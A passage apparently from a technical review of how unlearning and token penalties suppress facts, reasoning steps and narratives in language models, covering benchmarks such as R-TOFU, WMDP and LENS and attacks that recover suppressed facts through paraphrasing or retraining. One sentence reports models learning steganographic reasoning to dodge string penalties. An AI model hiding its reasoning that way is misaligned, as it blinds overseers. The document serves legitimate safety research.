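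Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, measured this directly by repeating the experiment with two controls. In one, they replaced the target sentence with an irrelevant sentence of similar length from another trace, avoiding shared content words where possible. In the other, they shuffled the target sentence's words. The table shows the percentage of questions where the answer changed, averaged over the four datasets.

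| Model | Original step | Irrelevant step | Shuffled step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.6 | 45.6 | 51.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 22.8 | 20.9 | 20.4 |

In the 8B model, training against an irrelevant sentence had about 60% as much effect on the answers as training against the real reasoning step. For example, the model chose eyeglasses when asked which object refracts light. Its answer changed when the researchers trained it against the step about eyeglasses, but also when they trained it against a sentence about how long something takes to decompose. Training against irrelevant sentences lowered the probability of the original step only about a ninth as much as training against the step itself. Specificity mostly stayed above 95%, so the usual check on side effects would not have exposed the problem.

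The comparison with shuffled sentences helps show whether the training removes a statement or just its vocabulary. Shuffled sentences changed the 8B model's answers 2.6 percentage points more often than irrelevant sentences did, and intact sentences changed them 11.6 points more often than shuffled ones. Some of the effect therefore seems to depend on what the sentence states.

These subtractions are rough. A model can often guess the original sentence from its shuffled words, which would make the control too effective. Shuffled and irrelevant sentences are also much less likely continuations of the trace than the real step, so the squeezing effect may make the controls disturb the model more than the original training does. They would then exaggerate how much of the effect is unrelated to the step.

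In the 70B model, removing the real step changed only slightly more answers than the controls did, and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it changed fewer. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more alternative routes to an answer. But they used the learning rate chosen for the 8B model, which no one has shown to suit a model nearly nine times as large.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied step unlearning to cases where a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, changed the model's answer but the trace did not mention the hint. Other researchers call such traces unfaithful. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that could be tested contained a step whose removal changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a trace can omit the hint and still reflect part of the model's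 reasoning. Their figures were similarly high for LLaMA-3-8B and lower for Gemma-3-4B. They did not include the controls for the effects of unlearning itself. Unlearning irrelevant sentences changed about 42% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers on two of the same datasets, so a result slightly above 50% would be weak evidence.

### Removing what a model knows about an author

In R-TOFU, the benchmark with 200 invented authors, the target is everything a model has learned about a person rather than one sentence. To get realistic traces, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each question to be about a real author, recorded how the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered it, then had GPT-4o write a trace about the invented author in the same style. For example, one question asks which award Xin Lee Williams won for *The City That Crumbled*. The trace names the Northern Star Award, includes a check of the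 name and concludes that it is correct, and the answer repeats it.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on these questions, traces and answers for ten epochs. They then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people, with 20 questions each). For gradient ascent, they masked the loss so that it applied to the trace, the answer or both. The masked part stayed in the input.

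They also used ordinary likelihood training to replace the forgotten content with text that expresses ignorance. They call this preference optimization, although its loss has no term that directly penalises the old text. In the version they propose, GPT-4o writes a new trace in which the model considers the question, becomes uncertain and reaches no conclusion. For the question about the award, the new trace contains questions about who Xin Lee Williams is and what the book is about, and the answer is a refusal. A second version replaces the trace with a brief apology, and a third trains the model to refuse after the original, fully informative trace.

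Each cell in the table gives utility, answer forgetting and trace forgetting, in that order. All three range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Training | 1% forgotten | 5% forgotten | 10% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent on the trace | 0.71, 0.57, 0.46 | 0.73, 0.34, 0.35 | 0.72, 0.33, 0.31 |
| Ascent on the answer | 0.65, 0.37, 0.18 | 0.68, 0.36, 0.02 | 0.61, 0.58, 0.13 |
| Ascent on both | 0.63, 0.38, 0.43 | 0.62, 0.36, 0.35 | 0.62, 0.34, 0.34 |
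| Reasoning that ends in "I don't know" | 0.60, 0.68, 0.53 | 0.61, 0.50, 0.32 | 0.63, 0.39, 0.18 |
| Brief apology, then refusal | 0.69, 0.34, 0.41 | 0.69, 0.28, 0.30 | 0.71, 0.25, 0.20 |
| Original trace, then refusal | 0.68, 0.92, 0.08 | 0.64, 0.77, 0.00 | 0.73, 0.26, 0.01 |

With 1% of authors forgotten, ascent on the trace alone beat ascent on the answer alone on all three scores, even in forgetting the answer. This may be because the trace in the training data already contains the name of the award. A penalty on the answer would then mostly teach the model not to repeat a name it has just written, and would do little to keep the name out of the trace. A penalty on the trace would make the name less likely to appear there, and when it is missing, the model can't copy it into the answer. Yoon and colleagues similarly argue that disrupting the trace blocks the steps that the model needs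 to reconstruct the answer.

The last row, at 1% and 5%, is the starkest case of suppressing an answer without its reasoning.

Penalising the trace and the answer together gave worse scores than penalising the trace alone at 1%. The researchers ran each method for up to five passes and reported the last pass with utility of at least 0.6. The run on both parts stopped after three passes and the run on the trace after four, so the extra penalty may have damaged the model before it could forget more.

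Adding a retain term made little difference here. Adding a KL term to ascent on the trace raised utility from 0.71 to 0.72 at 1% and lowered answer forgetting from 0.57 to 0.48.

### Why forgetting more authors looks harder

At 5% and 10%, ascent on the trace was no longer the best method for forgetting answers. It still had the highest average of the three scores among the ascent methods, mainly because it preserved utility. Training on reasoning that ends in "I don't know" had the best average at 1% and, narrowly, at 5%, but at 10% its average was lower than that of ascent on the trace.

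The drop in forgetting on larger sets of facts could come from weaker training on each fact, rather than from larger sets being harder to remove. The learning rate at 5% and 10% was a fifth of the rate at 1%. Ascent on the trace ran for four passes at 1% and 5% but only two at 10%, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of passes, a rough measure of how much training each text received, was a tenth as large at 10% as at 1%. The "I don't know" runs stopped after two passes at 1% and 5% and after one at 10%. However, the researchers chose these settings because of their results, and a stronger penalty on the larger sets might have damaged the model too much.

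### What the forgetting scores mean

Answer forgetting compares the new answer with the original on word overlap, sentence-embedding similarity, and whether the new answer logically implies the correct one. Trace forgetting combines two similarity measures that match each original step to the closest new one and GPT-4o's estimate of how much of the fact remains. The researchers subtract each similarity from 1 and take the harmonic mean, so a method has to do well on every component to score highly. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, give only 0.25.

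The resulting number is not the share of facts the model has forgotten. Before the model was trained on the invented authors, its answers already had a word overlap of 0.40 with the correct ones, presumably because they repeated words from the question and used ordinary phrases. Perfect forgetting would therefore give about 0.60 on this component, not 1. The scale also starts above zero. In *GUARD*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the model scored 0.16 for answer forgetting and 0.02 for trace forgetting before any unlearning. So the trace score of 0.02 for ascent on the answer at 5% means that the traces had hardly changed.

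Maccoby and Wang thought the benchmark's original scores could be misleading, so when they repeated gradient ascent on the reasoning trace, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether each answer still contained the fact in any wording. At 1%, 25 of the 40 answers did, another eight contained invented details, seven were incoherent and none was a coherent refusal. At 10%, 81% of answers still contained the fact, and 95% of the rest were inventions. Training on "I don't know" reasoning did better at 1%, where about a third of the answers still contained the fact, but at 10%, 84% did.

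Yan and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into protected words, alternatives and refusal words, and tracked the probability of each group through the trace and answer. After gradient ascent, probability moved to alternatives throughout the trace, peaking near the answer, and refusal words gained little. The softmax arithmetic predicts this for a model that has seen thousands of confident answers about authors. Once the model has written that a book "won the", the name of another award is far more likely to come next than an admission of ignorance.

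Whether an invented award counts as success depends on the purpose of the training. It keeps the private fact out of the answer, but it gives the user a false statement about a person, because the training removed the fact without stopping the model from answering confidently.

### Scrambling the internal representation

Instead of lowering the probability of chosen words, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, train the model to have meaningless hidden states when it processes forbidden reasoning. Their method, R2MU, builds on an earlier one called representation misdirection unlearning (RMU). For text in the forget set, RMU minimises

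‖M(x) − c·u‖²,

where M(x) is the hidden state at a chosen layer, u is a random vector and c sets its length. On the retain set, a similar loss keeps the hidden states close to those of the original model. Unlike gradient ascent, this has an endpoint, because the gradient shrinks as the hidden states approach the random target.

RMU did not fully remove hazardous knowledge from reasoning models' traces. It substantially lowered accuracy on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about such knowledge, but about a fifth of the 8B model's traces still contained relevant information, such as a reason to rule out a wrong option.

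R2MU therefore applies the random-vector loss to reasoning as well. The researchers divide each forbidden text into segments, add the marker that opens a reasoning trace to each one, and collect the reasoning that follows. They then train the hidden states for these traces towards the random vector. A further loss keeps the hidden states for mathematical reasoning close to those of the original model. The full objective is

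RMU loss + α · loss on forbidden traces + β · loss on mathematical traces,

where β is a weight unrelated to the one in NPO. Setting α and β to 1 worked best. The table shows the percentage of traces that leaked information and the accuracy on WMDP and on MATH-500, a mathematics test, for the 8B model.

| Training | Leaking traces | WMDP accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 61.8 | 86.0 |
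| RMU | 19.7 | 30.7 | 86.4 |
| RMU with a penalty on reflection words | 19.6 | 31.0 | 80.0 |
| R2MU without the mathematics loss | 1.0 | 32.4 | 0.0 |
| R2MU | 1.0 | 30.9 | 84.2 |

The model was unusable without the mathematics loss, but reasoned almost as well as before with it. Without that loss, the model seems to have learned to scramble all reasoning, probably because its training included only forbidden reasoning traces. The mathematics loss added examples of reasoning that should stay intact.

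R2MU acts on the hidden state before the model chooses any words, so it does not need a list of forbidden ones. If the hidden state no longer distinguishes the forbidden fact from noise, the model should also be less able to produce paraphrases that depend on that state. In that respect, R2MU comes closer to targeting content than a token penalty does. But it provides nothing for the model to write in place of the old reasoning, and the judge for WMDP counted irrelevant text as a success. On R-TOFU, Maccoby and Wang found that the model's answers after R2MU contained none of the forgotten facts, but nearly all of its responses to those questions were incoherent. A very low leak rate can therefore mean that the model can no longer write anything sensible on the subject.

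### Words, names and ideas

The third row of the R2MU table shows a direct test of a penalty on wording, which adds gradient ascent on words such as "wait" and "but". The theory is that a model that writes fewer of these words will reason less about forbidden subjects. The share of leaking traces hardly changed, and accuracy in mathematics fell by more than six points. Wang, Fan and colleagues explain that the penalty covered only short stretches of text, while models tend to write these words after reasoning for longer. A more precise penalty might have removed the words more thoroughly, but a fact can appear in the trace without them.

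A study of single steps with human raters casts further doubt on the idea that unlearning removes a sentence's meaning. Tutek and colleagues had 15 people rate 100 steps in total for how strongly each supported the model's answer. If unlearning removed what a step says, unlearning the most supportive steps should have lowered the probability of the original answer the most. The correlation was only 0.15. The researchers conclude that the steps a model relies on often look unimportant to people. Mitsuhashi and colleagues' controls suggest a simpler explanation for part of the mismatch, that some of the shifts had nothing to do with the step.

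Facts about a person are also easier to target than most reasoning. Almost any correct statement of Williams's prize will include "Northern Star", so penalizing that name in similar contexts affects nearly all the paraphrases. Paraphrases of the mistake in the shop example need not share any content word. Tutek and colleagues chose questions in ordinary language partly because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic. Gradient ascent left the fact it was meant to remove in most answers, even when that fact included a specific name, so a flawed step with no fixed vocabulary is likely to be harder to remove.

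## Tests with paraphrases, new prompts and retraining

After training a model against the sentence "The two changes cancel out", a developer can test how far the effect extends by using cases that are less and less similar to it.

| Test | In the shop example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, new words | Does the model write "Plus 25 and minus 25 make zero"? | Whether training suppressed more than the wording |
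| Related questions | Does it make the mistake about a rent that rises and falls by 10%? Can it still explain the mistake to a pupil? | Whether the effect reaches other problems, and whether it blocks legitimate uses |
| Changed ways of generating | Does it answer $80 when it has to skip its reasoning? | Whether the effect depends on the model's usual trace |
| Further training | How many new examples bring the mistake back? | How easily someone can undo the training |

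A developer removing a verbal tic needs only the first test, but one removing a private fact needs all four, because a user can rephrase a question and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model.

### Contradictions in dialogue

In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to suppress content with unlikelihood. They used pairs of sentences from conversations, labelled by whether the second followed from the first, was neutral or contradicted it. They trained a dialogue model with ordinary likelihood on the consistent and neutral replies, and with unlikelihood on every token of about 110,000 contradictory ones. The table gives the model's perplexity on held-out replies. Higher perplexity means the model finds a reply less likely.

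| Reply | Likelihood training only | With unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the first sentence | 12.5 | 248.9 |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Follows from it, same conversation | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Follows from it, matched only by its facts | 17.5 | 26.6 |

Before the unlikelihood penalty, the model gave a neutral reply a higher probability than a contradiction in only 18% of pairs, probably because a contradiction repeats many words of the sentence it contradicts. With the penalty, it did so in 78% of pairs.

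One pair of examples is better evidence of an effect on content than these averages. The perplexity of the reply "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9 when a speaker had already said they did not like running, but fell from 26.2 to 3.1 when a speaker had said they did. A penalty that only suppressed the words would have made the reply less likely in both cases.

The effect was much weaker in full conversations, where the perplexity of contradictions rose only from 35.9 to 63.5. At these average perplexities, a ten-token contradiction became about 300 times less likely, compared with about ten trillion times for the isolated pairs. The model still ranked the contradiction above a neutral reply about 30% of the time.

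The held-out contradictions also came from the same dataset as the training ones, so they tested new sentences but not new kinds of contradiction. Li and colleagues scored replies that they supplied and did not count how often the model contradicted itself in its own conversations. They also had about 300,000 acceptable replies to train on, which showed the model how acceptable replies differ from contradictory ones. A developer who has only flawed traces cannot provide that comparison.

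### Fewer copied words, the same content

*ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) aimed to change only the wording of a model's output, so that the model would stop reproducing its training data word for word. The researchers found 16,000 passages that a model could continue almost exactly from memory and had another model paraphrase each one. They then applied DPO, with the paraphrase as the preferred text and the original as the rejected one.

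The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. The web and book columns show the share of passages that the model largely reproduced when shown the opening. The creative writing column shows how much of the model's own stories, poems and speeches consisted of 11-word runs found in a large text collection.

| Training | Web | Books | Creative writing | Famous texts recalled on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
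| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Gradient ascent on books | 28.2 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| NPO on books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| Likelihood training on paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

Gradient ascent and NPO almost completely stopped the model from copying books, but their forget set was the same book dataset that supplied the test. They reduced copying only slightly for web text and barely at all in creative writing. ParaPO reduced copying in all three settings without training on any of the test passages. Training the model on paraphrases without penalising the originals had little effect.

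ParaPO also made the model nearly unable to recite famous texts when asked, though users want that kind of copying. A variant added an instruction to each training example saying whether copying was allowed. An instruction-tuned model trained this way, with ordinary preference data mixed in, recalled 27.5% of the famous texts when copying was allowed, compared with 28.0% before training, so the memorised text was evidently still in the weights. When copying was forbidden, its copying of web text fell from 19.9% to 7.6%.

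Even without that variant, the change was shallow. Training reduced copied 11-word runs in creative writing but left 5-word runs almost as common as before. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model starts to copy and departs from the original only after a long stretch. A span penalty has the same weakness. ParaPO also trains the model towards text with the same meaning, so a developer who measured only copying could mistake the result for forgetting.

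Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) found in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* that models penalised for using particular strings in their reasoning switched to other strings but still solved the task the same way.

### One fact, many questions

A model can also still reveal an unlearned fact when asked for it differently. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts and then made them unlearn the facts in one language. They measured the probability of the correct answer across 174 combinations of language and script, and also reworded the English questions in 25 ways.

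Stronger training usually suppresses more, so comparing methods after a fixed number of steps can be misleading. Skow and colleagues instead stopped each run once the probability of the answers, in the language used for unlearning, had fallen at least 95% of the way to its level in a model that had never seen the facts. The table gives this percentage when the model is tested in a different language. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with likelihood training on a retain set.

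| Method | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 91.0 | 81.8 | 30.0 |
| GradDiff | 96.4 | 110.5 | 71.1 |
| RMU | 91.1 | 63.5 | 18.0 |

GradDiff's 110.5% means it made the answers less likely than they are for a model that never learned them, which is excessive suppression rather than better forgetting. RMU's effect carried over to other languages worst of all, which is a reason for caution about methods that scramble hidden states.

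Results for individual questions vary widely around the averages. In one example, the researchers trained a model against Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. The probability of the correct answer to one such question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001, but when they wrote the same question in the usual Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. In an English example, the answer's probability after unlearning was 0.827 for a request beginning "Tell me the full name" and 0.621 for a reordered question beginning "What is the full name". In all three model families, answers remained most accessible when questions were reworded with a modal verb, such as "can" or "could".

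The theory of spread predicts that a penalty will reach contexts that the network represents similarly. Skow and colleagues used this idea to choose which languages to train in, by comparing hidden states for translations of harmless questions. This reduced the access that remained in the other languages by 7.8% to 27.3% compared with the average over possible choices. Similarity therefore helps predict where suppression will reach, but a good deal of access to the fact remained.

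*Cascade* (2026) tests each of 400 facts with the original question, a paraphrase, indirect questions, partial clues and explicit attempts at extraction, for a total of 4,400 answers per model. It then averages the success rates of the five kinds of prompt. An average is suitable when a developer wants a habit to become rare, but it understates the risk that a model will reveal a secret. If each of 25 phrasings had an independent 4% chance of revealing a fact, the average would be 4%, but the chance that at least one revealed it would be 64%.

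In 2025 work, Singh and colleagues recovered apparently forgotten facts by paraphrasing questions, and they recommended judging a model by its worst result. Yüce and colleagues followed that advice when testing penalties weighted token by token. Their learned weights improved the balance between forgetting and retained ability with each of four forget losses. That balance can improve because the penalty does less damage to retained abilities, so the result does not show that models trained with token-level penalties leak less under paraphrase than models trained with penalties on whole texts.

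### From a direct question to a masked one

A line of argument is more like a flawed reasoning step than a fact is, because it has no single name or date to penalise. In *Between Suppression and Collapse*, Makovska and Fletcher (2026) tried to suppress two political narratives, that NATO expansion forced Russia into war against Ukraine and that the United States exploits Taiwan and will abandon it. They used four models of roughly 12 billion parameters, in up to four languages.

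Their test, LENS, has four levels. In direct prompts, the researchers ask why the narrative is true. In attributed prompts, they say that some commentators believe it and ask for the commentators' logic. In contrastive prompts, they ask for a comparison with a rival explanation. In masked prompts, they keep the causal pattern but replace the countries with labels such as "State B". The forget set contained only the models' own answers to direct prompts, and the researchers trained on it with gradient ascent, NPO and two versions of ascent with a retain term.

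The table gives the percentage of answers that presented the narrative as credible. The before and after percentages are calculated from the absolute and relative falls that the paper reports.

| Narrative and prompt | Before | After | Relative fall | Unusable answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, direct | 66 | 17 | 74 | 14 |
| NATO, attributed | 69 | 23 | 66 | 12 |
| NATO, contrastive | 44 | 13 | 70 | 8 |
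| Taiwan, direct | 57 | 13 | 77 | 4 |
| Taiwan, attributed | 55 | 18 | 68 | 2 |
| Taiwan, contrastive | 29 | 12 | 58 | 2 |

Most of the suppression carried over to the attributed and contrastive prompts, although neither type appeared in the forget set. Unusable answers to direct NATO prompts would account for only 14 of the 49 points of suppression, even if all of them would otherwise have repeated the narrative.

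However, some of the figures are probably too favourable. Makovska and Fletcher chose the checkpoint to report partly by its results on attributed and contrastive prompts, then included the same answers in the final count. They also relied on an automatic classifier that they had checked only on direct answers. About a quarter of the direct answers it labelled as repeating the narrative did not do so by the strict human standard.

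It is not always desirable for suppression to carry over to attributed prompts either. When asked to summarise the view that NATO expansion caused the war, one model replied that Russian aggression caused it, not NATO expansion. This counts as successful suppression in the test, but the model no longer did what the user asked. A model trained this way against the mistake in the shop example might be unable to explain that mistake to a pupil.

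At the masked level, the researchers counted how often a model supplied the real countries along with the narrative. After training, this count rose from 0 to 43 out of 27,720 answers for the NATO narrative and from 40 to 68 for the Taiwan one. Both rates stayed below 0.25%, but the counts exclude answers that keep the argument in abstract form. For example, after training against the Taiwan narrative, one model still explained that "Island B" serves as a tool of "Power A". The general pattern of argument can thus survive after the model stops applying it to the named countries, though most people would have no reason to suppress it in that form.

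### The range between suppression and collapse

Each LENS run saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, up to step 260. Early checkpoints usually still repeated the narrative, and late ones often avoided it only because their answers were repetitive, broken or empty. To find the useful checkpoints in between, Makovska and Fletcher scored each one by multiplying the relative fall in the narrative by the square of the share of usable answers. A checkpoint that removed three quarters of the narrative and kept 90% of its answers usable would score 0.75 × 0.9², or about 0.61.

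No single stopping point worked across runs. In the English runs, the selected checkpoints ranged from step 40 to step 250, and their scores on the small set of answers used for selection ranged from 0.065 to 1. The run that scored 1 also drifted on unrelated prompts, where the perplexity of reference answers rose from about 2 to 220. Of the eight English runs in the paper's check for such drift, only two combined a high score with little drift. A developer who trains for a fixed number of steps, or who checks only whether the forbidden argument has gone, could therefore easily miss the usable range.

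### Skipping the reasoning

Software can also alter the reasoning trace without changing the model's weights. Yoon and colleagues tested unlearned models this way, forcing the trace to be empty in one setting and filling it in the other with a short statement saying that the model could answer without thinking much.

When the forget set contained 1% of the invented authors, the models' answers overlapped less with the forgotten ones as training went on. The overlap fell more slowly in both settings with little or no reasoning, and in some cases it ended up higher than with ordinary reasoning. The contrast was sharpest for a model trained to replace both its trace and its answer with a brief statement that it does not know. By the fourth pass, the answers seemed to be completely gone, but they came back when the researchers emptied or shortened the trace. This is probably because the model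 had learned to refuse after stating in its trace that it did not know, and the altered trace no longer contained that statement.

Conversely, a fact can disappear from the answer but remain in the trace. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested whether this means that the weights still hold the fact and the trace exposes it. They gave each of 60 invented authors a distinctive phrase, called a canary, and taught a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to restate the author's biography in its trace. They then applied NPO to the answers only. To test the model, they included the first six words of the phrase in the prompt and checked whether the full phrase appeared in the trace and in the answer.

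After 1,600 steps, the share of answers with the phrase had fallen from 100% to 60%, but 83% of traces still contained it. The researchers then removed the model's trace or replaced it with a short sentence that did not include the phrase, without changing the weights. They also repeated the experiment with a different random seed. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the phrase.

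| Contents of the trace | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | 60 | 68 |
| A short sentence about completing a fact | 37 | 100 |
| Nothing | 20 | 98 |

In the first run, removing the trace also removed the phrase from many answers, as expected if the model had been copying it from the trace. In the second run, removing the trace brought the phrase back almost every time, which resembles Yoon and colleagues' finding. Both runs used the same training design, so the difference between trace and answer does not measure how much the weights still hold. A test with shortened reasoning therefore needs more than one training run, because a single run could have given either result.

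In the first run, a failed answer was weak evidence that the model had lost the phrase. In 12 of the 14 cases where the phrase appeared only in the trace, the answer repeated the words from the prompt and then stopped. NPO seems to have taught the model to end its answer early in these cases. When the researchers supplied the phrase word by word, the model's top prediction for each next token was correct at least 90% of the time, whatever the trace contained. This suggests that much of the phrase was still available to the model, but they did not test it with the wrong author or scrambled opening words.

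Software that separates the trace from the answer can also create a false result. In a second model, based on Llama, most responses lacked the marker that closes the trace. The program counted these responses entirely as answer, so the phrase appeared to leak far more in answers than in traces. Counting them as trace would have reversed the result.

If users can read the trace, a private fact in it has still leaked, whether the model recalled it from the weights or repeated a learned template. The audit penalised only answers, so it does not show what penalising the trace would do.

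### How much training brings it back

Further training tests whether suppression lasts. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much medical research text a model must be trained on before it predicts such text as well as a same-sized model trained on unfiltered data. Their own method removes the most strongly medical documents from the pretraining data and, at regular intervals during pretraining, applies gradient ascent to some of the removed documents. The table shows results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The first column gives the rise in loss on the correct answers to medical questions, relative to the unfiltered model.

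| Method | Rise in medical loss before retraining | Tokens of medical text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Removing medical tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Removing documents, with ascent during pretraining | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Before retraining, RMU seemed to have suppressed medical knowledge slightly more than ascent had. But the model trained with ascent needed about 14 times as much retraining text to reach the same level of knowledge. A test of answers alone would therefore have ranked RMU higher, even though ascent was more resistant to retraining.

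Sharing the optimiser's running estimates, which badly harmed biology in the 113-million-parameter model, was misleading in the same way. It raised the loss on medical research text by 13.83, compared with 0.75 for separate estimates, but most of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of retraining. The model with shared estimates needed slightly less text to recover than the model with separate estimates.

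The resistance is small in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.01% of the pretraining text, or roughly 300 research articles of 7,000 tokens each. The resistance grew with model size, from 0.39 million tokens at 113 million parameters, but this trend may not continue in much larger models.

The researchers also compared ascent with six other suppression losses on the smallest model. One was the cut-off that stops ascent on a token once it is very unlikely. Another pulled the 5,000 highest logits towards their average, and two pushed the model towards uniform or maximally uncertain predictions. The last two trained the model to imitate a weaker predictor of medical text, either an early version of itself or a smaller model trained on filtered data. Plain ascent gave the best trade-off between resistance to retraining and general performance, and it seemed to keep that advantage at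 224 million parameters.

Glarou and Jaggi suggest that ascent works well because it does not specify what the model should predict instead, leaving the model to learn useful predictions from ordinary pretraining. A finished model no longer receives that training. The comparison did not include unlikelihood or NPO.

Rapid recovery does not prove that the knowledge was still in the weights. The model that had never seen the most medical documents recovered fastest, learning the subject from 0.10 million tokens. To show that a suppressed mistake was still there, a developer would have to retrain a comparable model that had never made the mistake and find that it took longer to learn the mistake than the suppressed model took to relearn it.

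Later training on harmless text can restore suppressed material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that standard unlearning mostly suppresses the template of an answer, so training on text with the same structure can bring back both the template and the fact. The researchers therefore reworded the forget set in varied sentence structures before unlearning. They then tried to recover the facts by supplying the answer's template in the prompt, which succeeded 30% of the time at step 25 of unlearning and never at later steps. For the shop example, this would mean penalising the mistake in many different sentence structures, since copies of "The two changes cancel out" with new prices would all share one template.

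## Measured effects on fluency and calibration

Suppression is of little use if it makes the model's text incoherent or its confidence poorly calibrated. The earliest measurements are encouraging, because researchers first used unlikelihood training to make text more fluent.

### Less repetition with a mild penalty

In 2019, Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue 50-word openings for another 100 words. They used greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely next word. About 43% of the four-word sequences in a continuation were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human-written text. One continuation, about a song with lyrics in several languages, kept repeating the word "Portuguese".

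The token-level penalty was applied throughout training. The sequence-level penalty was added in a further 1,500 updates, about half of which used the model's initial loss. The table gives results on test articles. Beam search decodes text by tracking several continuations at once, here ten, and keeping the most probable.

| Training | Repeated sequences, greedy (%) | Repeated sequences, beam search (%) | Different words used, greedy | Perplexity |
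|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2 | 52.3 | 10,800 | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3 | 33.6 | 13,200 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7 | 1.9 | 13,100 | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8 | 1.3 | 15,400 | 26.72 |
| Text by people | 0.6 | | 19,800 | |

The token-level penalty raised perplexity by 5% and still left more than a quarter of the sequences repeated. The sequence-level penalty removed much more repetition and slightly lowered perplexity. Perplexity hardly reflects the improvement because it measures predictions after human-written text, while repetition builds up when the model continues its own text.

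Paid raters chose the more natural of two continuations. They preferred the model with both penalties to the likelihood model in 41 of 50 comparisons, and the model with only the token-level penalty in 17 of 30, which could be chance. When the likelihood model used nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most likely words, paid raters preferred the model with both penalties in 47 of 80 comparisons and language researchers preferred it in 30 of 36. Human-written text beat the model with both penalties in 46 of 72 comparisons.

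Fluency improved because the penalized words were themselves the problem. The model gave repeated phrases a high probability, so the unlikelihood loss penalized them strongly and had little effect on words that already had a low probability. The likelihood loss also trained the model to predict suitable words in their place. A flawed reasoning step is harder to target because most of its words are harmless and there may be no correct continuation to train on.

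The effect depends on which words are penalised. Welleck and colleagues also tried penalising random words in the model's continuations instead of repeated phrases. With 10% of the words penalised, greedy repetition on the validation articles fell from 42.9% to 25.3%, while targeting repeats lowered it to 13.0%. Random penalties probably helped because many of the penalised words were part of a repeat. With 90% of the words penalised, greedy repetition was almost unchanged at 43.4%, and the model used half as many different words as before.

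The harm to fluency is easier to see in a pretrained model. Sequence-level unlikelihood reduced repetition in a medium-sized GPT-2 from 50.6% to 4.2% and perplexity on Wikipedia text from 20.75 to 18.49. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered perplexity to 15.82, so the penalized model achieved less than half of that improvement. Part of the gap may be because the penalized model received fewer likelihood updates.

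The method also worked outside continuous prose. In *Diverse Keyphrase Generation with Neural Unlikelihood Training*, Bahuleyan and El Asri (2020) found that 26.6% of the keyphrases a likelihood-trained model wrote for scientific articles were duplicates, compared with 0.1% in the reference lists. Adding an unlikelihood loss and a loss for predicting several words ahead made the model's lists much more varied while keeping their quality similar.

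### Side effects on unrelated words

Jiang and colleagues objected that unlikelihood raises the logits of words that are neither correct nor forbidden, and that these words may then become the new repetitions. The likelihood loss pushes the same words down, so the outcome depends on which push is stronger. With several forbidden words, the combined loss raises an unrelated word's logit whenever

α · Σ p(c)/(1 − p(c)) > 1,

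where the sum runs over the forbidden words. At α = 1, three forbidden words with a probability of 0.3 each are enough, because their odds add up to 1.29. Token-level unlikelihood forbids nearly every earlier word in the text, so this can happen even when no single forbidden word is very likely.

Their own loss leaves unrelated words alone and, as described earlier, nearly eliminated repetition. On 512-token texts, its perplexity was 18.72, compared with 18.01 for likelihood training and 18.93 for token-level unlikelihood, so the paper's description of the effect as minor is fair there. On 50-token texts, however, its perplexity was 64.01, compared with 25.95 and 26.63. With greedy decoding, the model also reused single words less than people do (22% against 30%), which is not necessarily better because people have to repeat words such as "the".

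The learning rate also affected fluency. When Jiang and colleagues trained with sequence-level unlikelihood at their usual learning rate, they measured less repetition than at a tenth of that rate, but the model often produced ungrammatical strings of the same token. They chose the lower rate despite its worse repetition score.

### How gradient ascent collapses

Gradient ascent has no likelihood term to preserve the model's other predictions, and its updates are largest for text that is already unlikely. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors. They compared the model with one trained without the forget set, and counted forgetting as meaningful if the two did not differ significantly in a statistical test (p > 0.05).

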